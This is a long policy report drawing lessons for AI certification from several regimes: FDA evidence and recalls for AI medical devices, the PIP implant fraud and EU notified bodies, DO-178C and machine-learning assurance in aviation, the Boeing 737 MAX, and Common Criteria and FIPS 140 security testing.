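Few AI devices have a public record as full as the ImmunoScore's. Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public information on each device by hand. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) did the same for *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the data. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched a public registry for trials linked to the devices.

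| Study | AI devices covered | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | 4.5% gave the demographics of the people tested, and 18% gave the number of test sites. Six reported randomised trials and three reported patient outcomes. |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | 56% reported a clinical study, 24% stated that there was none, and 20% did not say. Of the 505 studies, 12 were randomised and another 41 were prospective. 29% gave data by sex and 23% by age. |
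| Li and colleagues | 1,247, to July 2025 | About 10% described prospective testing, with little change over time. The share with tests at several sites rose from 20% to over 50%. |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | 34 had a registered trial, and three of those trials mainly measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. |

A prospective study collects its data after the researchers have planned the test, which makes it harder to pick convenient records.

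These figures measure what companies and the FDA made public, which is less than what the FDA saw. A 510(k) application now averages over 1,000 pages, while public summaries average about 11. The registry search also missed some studies. It found 34 trials among 1,357 devices, but Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 prospective or randomised studies in a smaller group of devices. Some devices may not need a clinical study, for example if the AI only speeds up a scan and engineers can check image quality on test objects.

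Reporting is probably improving. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024, and 46% of their summaries reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the people tested. That is ten times the share Lin and colleagues found for earlier devices, though the two studies may have used different counting methods. Only 17% of the 2024 devices had a predetermined change control plan.

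In the EU, manufacturers must give clinical evidence to the assessor but not to the public, so buyers rely on published papers. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of 173 products on the European market in 2023, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Only 31% had evidence about effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs, and fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the vendor.

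Missing demographic data can hide large differences. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, examined 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Just 77 gave both the number of patients in a group, such as women or older people, and the product's performance for that group. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients, the sensitivity for that group could be as low as

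S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

which is the result if every missed case belongs to that group. For a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%, tested on groups that were 47% women, the figure for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the formula gives a number below zero, so the product could miss every case in the group. Such extremes are unlikely, but an overall score cannot rule them out.

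### Recalls and missing validation

If clinical testing catches faults, devices without it should have more recalls. Recalls include corrections, such as software fixes, as well as removals from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices on the 510(k) route. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

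Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. The raw figures look much like Lee's:

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
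| Software and hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The last two rows suggest another explanation. Hardware breaks, and a scanner with some AI inside may be less likely to have a clinical study than a program that diagnoses disease. Once Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other factors, the link between clinical studies and recalls became weak. They estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one, and the intervals overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their figure of 2.8 may be too high.

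Some recalls are for faults that a study of diagnostic accuracy would probably have missed. Lin and colleagues list one device recalled for low battery life and another for a faulty locking mechanism. They also list a product recalled for low sensitivity, which such a study might well have caught.

Li and colleagues looked at reports of malfunctions and injuries instead of recalls. Devices with clinical testing received their first report at less than half the rate of devices without it. Devices whose predicate had been recalled received their first report at 6.5 times the rate of other devices. Li and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the second result may be partly because complicated devices tend to have complicated predicates.

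Together, the studies make it likely that devices without clinical testing cause somewhat more problems than tested ones, but they do not show how many recalls additional testing would have prevented.

### The PIP breast implants

In the EU, private notified bodies do much of the work that the FDA does in the United States. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer hires one to audit its quality system and review its technical documentation. Under the 1993 medical devices directive, the notified body also examined the design of the riskiest products, including breast implants, and carried out surveillance.

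The French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland in 1997. TÜV reviewed the implant design, which specified an approved medical silicone gel, and audited PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It never examined the implants or PIP's business records.

PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone, and staff hid the evidence before TÜV's visits. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants, and Medical Xpress (2013) reported that more than 16,000 had already had theirs removed. A French court convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other executives of fraud in December 2013.

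Courts took much longer to decide whether TÜV shared the blame. A French court held it liable in November 2013. According to the law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the court thought a thorough inspection could have uncovered the fraud. FDAnews reported that an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the ruling in 2015 because it found that TÜV had no duty to take samples or test the implants.

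Germany's top civil court had already asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in April 2015 what the directive required. The EU court held in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply (European Court of Justice, 2017). *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* (Simmons & Simmons, 2017) explains that a notified body could also be liable to patients, under conditions set by national law.

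National courts disagreed on whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. France's top court annulled the Aix ruling in 2018. In 2021 a Versailles appeal court cleared TÜV, and a few months later a Paris appeal court found it negligent. German courts rejected every claim, in more than 240 decisions according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), and concluded that a notified body could not have detected the fraud. A patient harmed by the same implant could therefore have a claim against the certifier in one country but not in another.

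Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, writes that the case heavily influenced the EU's new rules. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and in force for most purposes since May 2021, closes several of the gaps that PIP used:

- Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, in addition to yearly audits.
- They must test samples of the product, taken from the factory or the market.
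- For the riskiest devices, they must check, where appropriate, that the materials a company bought match the number of devices it made.
- A company that wants to rely on a competitor's evidence for an implant needs a contract that gives it access to the competitor's technical documentation.
- National authorities have to reassess every notified body, together with experts from the Commission and other member states.

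The check on materials is the most directly useful against a fraud like PIP's, because the company bought far too little approved gel for the implants it sold. An auditor can find such a shortfall using invoices and simple arithmetic. The visits are a weaker safeguard, since a company could sell a bad product for years between them.

### Queues for notified bodies

The reassessment left Europe short of assessors just as every existing device needed a new certificate. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the notified bodies' association Team-NB, counts 18 designated bodies in 2020 and 42 in 2023. Capacity is also uneven. Of the 41 members that supplied data for 2025, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each and 33 had issued fewer than 300.

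By February 2025, manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications, and notified bodies had issued 12,177 certificates and rejected 650 applications, according to ECA Academy's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis 2026-2027*, a trade guide (Chen, 2026), puts the totals for October 2025 at 33,175 applications and 17,549 certificates. Over those eight months, the gap between applications and certificates shrank only slightly, from about 16,300 to 15,600. If notified bodies kept issuing certificates at the same rate, closing the gap would take nearly two years, even with no new applications.

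Manufacturers as well as assessors contributed to delays. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that 60% of notified bodies in a Commission survey took 13 to 18 months to certify a quality system and product together, and 29% took longer. On average, the manufacturer had the file for 58% of the process. Notified bodies most often refused applications for being incomplete.

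More than half of device companies in the EU had also cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules, according to a study for the Commission cited by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Antonissen and colleagues found that the number of new AI radiology products on the European market fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. They attribute the fall partly to the regulation and partly to a saturated market. In 2023 the EU gave makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get their new certificates, which delayed the stricter rules for products already in use.

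A legislature that tightens the rules for assessors should therefore designate enough of them before products must comply. It could also have the riskiest products assessed first. The AI Act will lengthen the wait for medical device certification, because medical notified bodies will also assess the AI in the devices they certify.

### Where AI differs

Some of the medical safeguards are easier to apply to AI. An assessor has to buy an implant and usually destroy it to test it, but can test a hosted assistant by opening an account and sending it questions. The closest equivalent of PIP's fraud would be to show the assessor one model and serve customers another, and comparing the two models' answers could expose that within a day. Companies can also run diagnostic software on stored records from twenty hospitals without risk to any patient, so they have less excuse for testing it at only one.

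Trials that measure patient outcomes are harder to run. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that software may be obsolete by the time a long trial ends, but they still want such trials, with at least 2,000 participants, after a device reaches the market. A regulator could reconcile long trials with changing software by requiring a trial of one version and limiting how far later versions may depart from it.

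Similarity is weaker evidence for AI than for most physical products. Two surgical screws of the same alloy and dimensions will bear about the same load, but neural networks with the same design and purpose can behave differently if their developers trained them on data from different patients, as the Epic model's varying results between hospitals suggest. A scheme that accepts comparison with an older AI system should at least require the same test on the same data for both systems.

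Intended use is the hardest part of the medical model to transfer, because a public chatbot has too many uses to test them all. Device law also depends largely on what the manufacturer says its product is for. A company that sells a chatbot "for general information, not medical advice" makes no medical claim, even if millions of people describe their symptoms to it. The rule that kept the ImmunoScore's claims narrow would therefore give the chatbot's provider an incentive to make no medical claims at all.

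An AI scheme could avoid this by considering how people use a system as well as its label. A chatbot provider can estimate from its own records what share of conversations concern health. If the share is large, the scheme could require doctors to judge the chatbot's answers to a sample of users' health questions, regardless of the terms of service.

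## Lessons from aircraft software certification

A clinical study can measure how often a sepsis tool misses cases, because it misses them fairly often. Software that flies an airliner has to fail so rarely that no practical test could measure the rate. Aviation regulators therefore also examine how engineers built and checked it. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to meet their software rules. Manufacturers may propose another method, but few do.

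### Severity levels and objectives

Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen to the aircraft if a system failed. The answer determines the software's level, which in turn determines how many objectives the developers have to meet:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 |
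| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 |

Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing this kind of software, also counts 33 objectives at level A, 21 at B and 8 at C that someone other than the author has to check. Some other published counts are three lower at each level. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a manufacturer that uses the standard should satisfy every objective for the software's level, so good work on one objective does not make up for a gap in another.

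The rates in the table apply to failures of the aircraft's systems, and engineers use them mainly to calculate how much backup hardware those systems need. DO-178C does not set a failure rate for the software itself.

### One requirement from end to end

DO-178C requires developers to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An invented example for a landing gear warning might look like this:

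| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| System requirement | SYS-7: The aircraft shall warn the pilots if they are about to land with the wheels up. |
| High-level software requirement | HLR-31: The software shall turn on the warning within 1 second when the aircraft is below 800 feet, the flaps are set for landing and at least one wheel is not locked down. |
| Low-level software requirement | LLR-112: Ten times a second, the software shall check the three conditions in HLR-31. It shall turn the warning on if all three are true and off otherwise. |
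| Code | File gear_warning, lines 240 to 246 |
| Test | TC-88: Set the height to 790 feet, the flaps to landing and the left wheel to unlocked. The warning should come on within 1 second. |
| Result | Software version 2.3 turned on the warning after 0.1 seconds. Pass. |

An auditor can follow these links forward from SYS-7 to check that somebody implemented and tested the warning, or back from line 240 to find out why that line exists. Code with no link to a requirement is a problem even if it works, because nobody has decided what it should do.

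### Coverage, independence and tools

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The gear warning depends on three conditions, and four tests are enough to cover them thoroughly:

| Test | Below 800 feet | Flaps set for landing | A wheel not locked | Expected warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | On |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Off |
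| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Off |

If the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and" between the last two conditions, either one would trigger the warning below 800 feet, but tests 1 and 2 would still pass. Together, those tests run every statement and produce both outcomes, which is all the coverage that levels C and B require. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), meaning the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. That requires tests 3 and 4, either of which would expose the mistake.

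Coverage measures only the code that exists. If the programmer had forgotten the flaps, tests 1, 2 and 4 would fully cover the remaining code without revealing the omission. Engineers therefore write the tests from the requirements and use coverage to find code that those tests never reached.

"Independence" in DO-178C means that the person who checks a piece of work did not produce it. Both people can work for the same company, so the check is still first-party assessment under ISO/IEC's definitions.

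Developers also have to qualify a software tool if it replaces a check and nobody verifies its output. A tool that writes flight code needs stricter qualification than one that measures test coverage, because it can add a fault to the aircraft rather than only miss one. EASA (2026) wants to treat AI tools in much the same way. AI test schemes could copy this rule for the language models they use to mark answers. Either people would check every mark, or the laboratory would first have to establish how often the model marks wrongly.

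### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, it needs

3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 34 years on 10,000 units running day and night. If the company changes the software, it strictly has to start again.

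The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, even if the target were met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

They also give a simple formula for what a clean test establishes. If a program runs for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

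t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Anyone who wants much more confidence than this needs evidence from outside the test.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider several shortcuts, including fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after engineers removed the first bug to 0.08% after they removed the sixth. But each remaining bug takes longer to find. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on which of the six programs was being tested.

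Another shortcut is to have three teams write separate versions and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every team, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. An AI developer who uses a second model to catch the first one's mistakes should expect the same problem.

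Faster testing is more promising, but only for some systems. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need about 16 months of testing. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time. Computers have become much faster since 1993, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are correct.

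### What evidence about process is worth

Regulators also accept evidence that the developers worked carefully, rather than refusing to approve such software or setting a more modest target. Software does not wear out, so every failure comes from a mistake in the requirements, design or code. Careful engineers who check each other's work should make fewer mistakes and find more of them. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data about development because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

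Littlewood and Strigini object that none of this measures reliability. In their summary, which they admit some people called a caricature, the previous edition of the standard demanded a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted an inadequate substitute. Meeting 71 objectives makes it more likely that the software has no faults at all, but it does not show how often software with a remaining fault would fail. A good track record adds less than one might expect. If a method has succeeded in n projects out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

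(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes in ten attempts can still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next one fails. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that the industry has collected little evidence on which practices work.

Fatal airliner accidents caused by code that departed from its requirements are extremely rare, and defenders of DO-178C can cite this record. It is good evidence that the whole system of rules, experienced companies and trained pilots works, but it took decades to accumulate and is weak support for a new kind of software from a company that has never built an aircraft.

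Most claims about AI products, such as how often a banking assistant quotes the wrong fee, can be tested directly because they do not involve extremely low failure rates. A certification scheme has no good reason to accept evidence about the development process in place of test results for these claims. Where the required failure rate is too low to test, the certificate should name the practices the company followed and not imply a failure rate.

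### Why machine learning breaks the chain

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why DO-178C fits neural networks badly. A network that recognises runways from an aircraft's camera, for instance, learns from example pictures. Nobody writes low-level requirements for it, so an auditor cannot trace any of its weights to a requirement. Measuring test coverage is also useless, because every picture exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100%.

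EASA's replacement is *learning assurance*, which requires developers to show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on new data and tolerate small disturbances. The records link the requirements to the datasets, the training run, the exact version of the model and its test results, rather than to code. Developers also have to check that the model performs as well on the aircraft's less powerful computers as it did on the ones that trained it.

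This evidence applies only within the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the model is meant to work. For the runway detector, it might be paved runways in daylight, with visibility above 5 kilometres and the aircraft between 200 and 1,000 feet. The company needs pictures from the whole domain, including difficult combinations such as a wet runway and a low sun. If it starts to snow, the test results no longer apply, so the system should detect the snow or the pilots should know not to rely on the detector. This domain resembles the intended purpose in the AI Act but is easier to check, because an assessor can compare its ranges with the data to find gaps. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers a method for deriving the domain, and notes that EASA does not specify which tools or processes developers should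 use to meet its objectives.

### The standard and the two regulators

EUROCAE and SAE International, a US engineering association, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write ARP6983 / ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aviation. The standard is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on draft 7, gives a target date of June 2026 and reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

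Draft 7 covers models that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards. Developers must not use it above level C. The draft treats one or more models and the data processing around them as a single unit, which engineers build into ordinary software or hardware under the existing standards. The first edition leaves out security and human factors, which the committee is covering in separate reports. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

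The regulators have taken different approaches. EASA is writing general rules first. The AI Act leaves the assessment of aircraft to aviation law, but that law is meant to reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA published its first proposal for doing this, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation in 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward such requirements. EASA also took comments until 12 August 2026 on a concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present.

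The FAA published a roadmap in 2024 but has no detailed rules for machine learning. It learns from individual applications, including one from Collins Aerospace for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function is only level D. Collins described the network, its domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

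Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasizes the development process over the finished model. The agency wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the installed system meets them. This concern is close to Littlewood and Strigini's objection, and it is easier to address at level C. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 simulators could run in four months if the simulation were realistic enough. Testing cannot demonstrate the rate required at level A. Neither regulator has an accepted method for machine learning at that level, though *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) explores one.

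### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, who worked in a company unit that the FAA supervised. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated approval of most of the plans for certifying the 737 MAX to this unit.

The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In the original design, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version relied on a single angle sensor.

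The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight repeatedly triggered MCAS until the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so perfect traceability and coverage would not have prevented the crashes. The mistake was in the assumptions behind the requirements. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", not "catastrophic", partly because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Under DO-178C, a severity rating that is too low reduces the rigour required in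 all later development and verification.

Much of this information never reached the FAA staff who needed it. The transport department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the more powerful MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the agency had received information about MCAS in fragments. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about the change.

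Delegation made these gaps worse. A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

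Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It made several changes:

- The FAA has to approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects for this role, and assign its own advisers to them.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and face penalties for interfering with the authorised employees.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical new design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

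The law kept delegation, and the employees still depend on the manufacturer for their pay. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on salaries and layoffs. This is a serious weakness, given that auditors' reports in Gujarat improved greatly under a system that changed who chose and paid them.

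The rule on assumptions is the most useful one for AI schemes to copy. Boeing made MCAS more dangerous after the first safety assessment, and too few of the people who could have questioned the change knew about it. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, providers judge their own changes, so nobody outside the company would have to review a change like this.

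## Lessons from software testing and security certification

Governments buy firewalls, smart cards and encryption software that spies and criminals will try to break. They can rarely inspect the code themselves, so they rely on two certification regimes from the 1990s. The Common Criteria sets different requirements for different types of product, while FIPS 140, a US government standard for encryption, applies the same list of requirements to every product. The 2024 ISO/IEC working draft advises owners of AI schemes to take account of existing cybersecurity schemes like these.

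### Security targets and protection profiles

ISO/IEC 15408, the standard behind the Common Criteria, is a catalogue of security requirements. A vendor picks the ones that suit its product and writes a *security target*, which describes the product, the threats it should resist, the conditions it assumes and the requirements it claims to meet. A laboratory licensed by the national certification body evaluates the product against this document. The certification body then reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

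A vendor that writes its own target can leave out weak points. Suppose a firewall filters traffic well but has a poorly protected remote administration page. The vendor could define the evaluated product to exclude that page. The certificate would still be accurate, and a buyer would have to read the target to notice the omission.

A *protection profile* is a set of requirements that a government or an industry committee writes for a whole type of product. Every firewall, for example, is evaluated against the same threats, so buyers can compare the results. The United States accepts only evaluations that match an approved profile with nothing left out or added. For AI assistants that can make payments, a profile might require that no text in a customer's document can trigger a transfer, and list the kinds of document the laboratory must test.

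A profile covers only the threats its authors thought of, and somebody has to keep it up to date. The current edition of the Common Criteria dates from 2022, but the US scheme was still converting its profiles to it in April 2026, according to ICMC's conference summary *ACMVP Adoption Roadmap* (2026). Attacks on language models change quickly, so a profile for AI assistants that took four years to update would miss many of them.

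### What a higher evaluation level means

The Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL2 the evaluators test the product and see an outline of its design. At EAL4 they also examine source code, and EAL7 requires mathematical proofs about the design. At higher levels, the evaluators also assume more capable attackers.

A Common Criteria evaluation assurance level (EAL) describes how closely evaluators examined the parts of a product that its security target covers. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean a more secure product, though buyers often read it that way. A firewall certified at EAL4 for only its login page and audit log could be worse at blocking attacks than one certified at EAL2 for everything it does.

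Microsoft's Windows 2000 obtained an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. It was evaluated against a profile meant for systems whose users are well managed and not hostile, conditions that do not hold on the internet. In August 2003 the Blaster worm, a kind of attack the certificate did not cover, spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP.

Close examination can also miss a fault within the scope. In 2017 researchers found that security chips made by Infineon had been generating encryption keys that an attacker could work out. Some of the chips had been certified at EAL5 or above. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

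An AI scheme with numbered levels would invite the same mistake. If "level 3" meant that assessors had seen the training records, many buyers would probably read it as a safety rating. Describing the access in words and reporting the test results separately would be clearer.

### When countries accept each other's certificates

About 30 countries have signed an arrangement to recognise Common Criteria certificates, so a vendor doesn't need a separate evaluation in each country. Certification bodies in the arrangement check each other's work from time to time.

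The members originally recognised certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they narrowed the arrangement to certificates that follow an internationally agreed profile, or that go no higher than EAL2. Evaluations at higher levels depend more on the evaluators' judgement, which another country cannot easily check. European countries recognised each other's certificates at higher levels for products such as smart cards, where their laboratories had long experience of the same attacks.

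Mutual recognition of AI certificates would be valuable because companies sell the same model worldwide. But a government could not sensibly accept a passing result from another country while differences like the one between the Singaporean and South Korean institutes' results remain unexplained. Countries could start by recognizing a few narrow tests whose results laboratories have already shown they can reproduce.

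### Testing an algorithm against known answers

FIPS 140 applies to *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs documents and protects keys. US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use modules that have passed testing against it. The United States and Canada jointly run the validation programme, which has passed more than 5,000 modules, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016). Accredited independent laboratories test the modules, and the programme reviews every report. The programme's term for the outcome is "validation", but in ISO/IEC terminology it is certification.

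The first stage tests the algorithms. SHA-256, for example, turns any message into a 256-bit "digest", which computers use to detect changes to a file. The test goes roughly like this:

1. The laboratory tells NIST's server what the module can do, such as calculate SHA-256 digests for messages of up to 65,536 bits.
2. The server generates a set of messages and sends them.
3. The module calculates a digest for each message. For the three letters "abc", a standard published example, the answer has 64 characters, starting with ba7816bf and ending with f20015ad.
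4. In a longer test, the module hashes a starting value, builds the next message from its last three digests, and repeats this 1,000 times before reporting an answer. It does this 100 times in a row, so one wrong digest spoils all the later answers.
5. The laboratory returns the results, and the server compares them with its own. A single wrong bit is a failure.

Nobody has to judge whether an answer is good enough, and a vendor gains nothing by memorising old answers because the server can generate as many new questions as needed. Some algorithms need random numbers. For ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers, the server supplies them so that there is still one right answer. For some kinds of signature, the module chooses its own random values and the server checks that the signature is valid.

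The second stage takes much longer and covers the rest of the module, including how it stores keys, controls access and tests itself. The certificate also states what the programme did not establish. For example, NIST's *Certificate #5247*, for a module used with the programming language Go, gives no assurance about the minimum strength of the keys the module generates. AI certificates could carry a similar warning on the first page.

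### Queues and automated testing

The programme has struggled with the workload. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that the programme began accepting modules for review under the current edition, FIPS 140-3, in 2022, but only 19 had finished review by February 2024. The programme then offered provisional certificates to modules already waiting. Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing laboratory, said this had not shortened the process significantly. He estimated that about 15 people were handling the whole programme, and counted 236 modules in process in September 2025.

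In January 2026 the programme manager, David Hawes, said the last 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days (CyberScoop, *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities*, 2026). He also said the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, despite staff cuts.

By 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had shrunk to 181 modules. Of the 172 it named, only 13 were waiting for a review to begin, nine of them for less than five weeks. A further 69 were in review, and 71 were at the stage where the programme and the laboratory resolve comments. The queue for review has therefore almost gone, and most of the remaining delay comes from the review itself and the resulting corrections.

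The Go module's record shows the improvement. According to the dates in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, version 1.0.0 spent 344 days on the list and the next submission spent 198. Even so, version 1.0.0 was well out of date by the time it was certified. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) announced its certificate and reported that version 1.26.0, already part of a newer release of Go, had just joined the list.

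Delays like these have become more serious because governments want to replace encryption that a quantum computer could break. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added two post-quantum algorithms in April 2025 and received its certificate 19 months later, in November 2026. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) counts 23 of 854 certificate records that cover either algorithm. A federal agency could therefore be under pressure to switch but have few products it is allowed to use. Suppliers also have to build the certified library into their products and test it there, which adds to the delay.

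So far, automation has helped most with the algorithm tests. For the second stage, Hawes described reviewers reading hundreds of pages, including unsearchable PDFs. NIST wants laboratories to submit structured evidence that software can check, and hopes to reduce the process to days. NCCoE's *New Publication* (2026) announced a draft guide to the new system, with comments open until 1 June 2026. The new system should speed up the review of evidence, but laboratories will still need people for physical tests, such as trying to open a tamper-proof case.

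### A flaw in a certified security key

Yubico sells YubiKeys, small USB devices that prove a user's identity at login. It made a series for customers who needed FIPS certification, and NIST's *Certificate #3204* (2018) covered that series.

In March 2019 Yubico found that its FIPS-certified YubiKeys were using predictable numbers where they needed random ones. According to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019), the FIPS self-tests that ran at power-up left some of their data in the memory meant to hold random values. As a result, up to 80 of the 256 bits that should have been random in one common type of signature were fixed. An attacker who collected several of these signatures could reconstruct the private key and impersonate the user, though Yubico saw no evidence that anyone had. Uncertified YubiKeys did not have the fault, so the certified ones were less secure in this respect.

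An algorithm test would not have revealed the problem, because a signature made with a predictable number still passes as valid.

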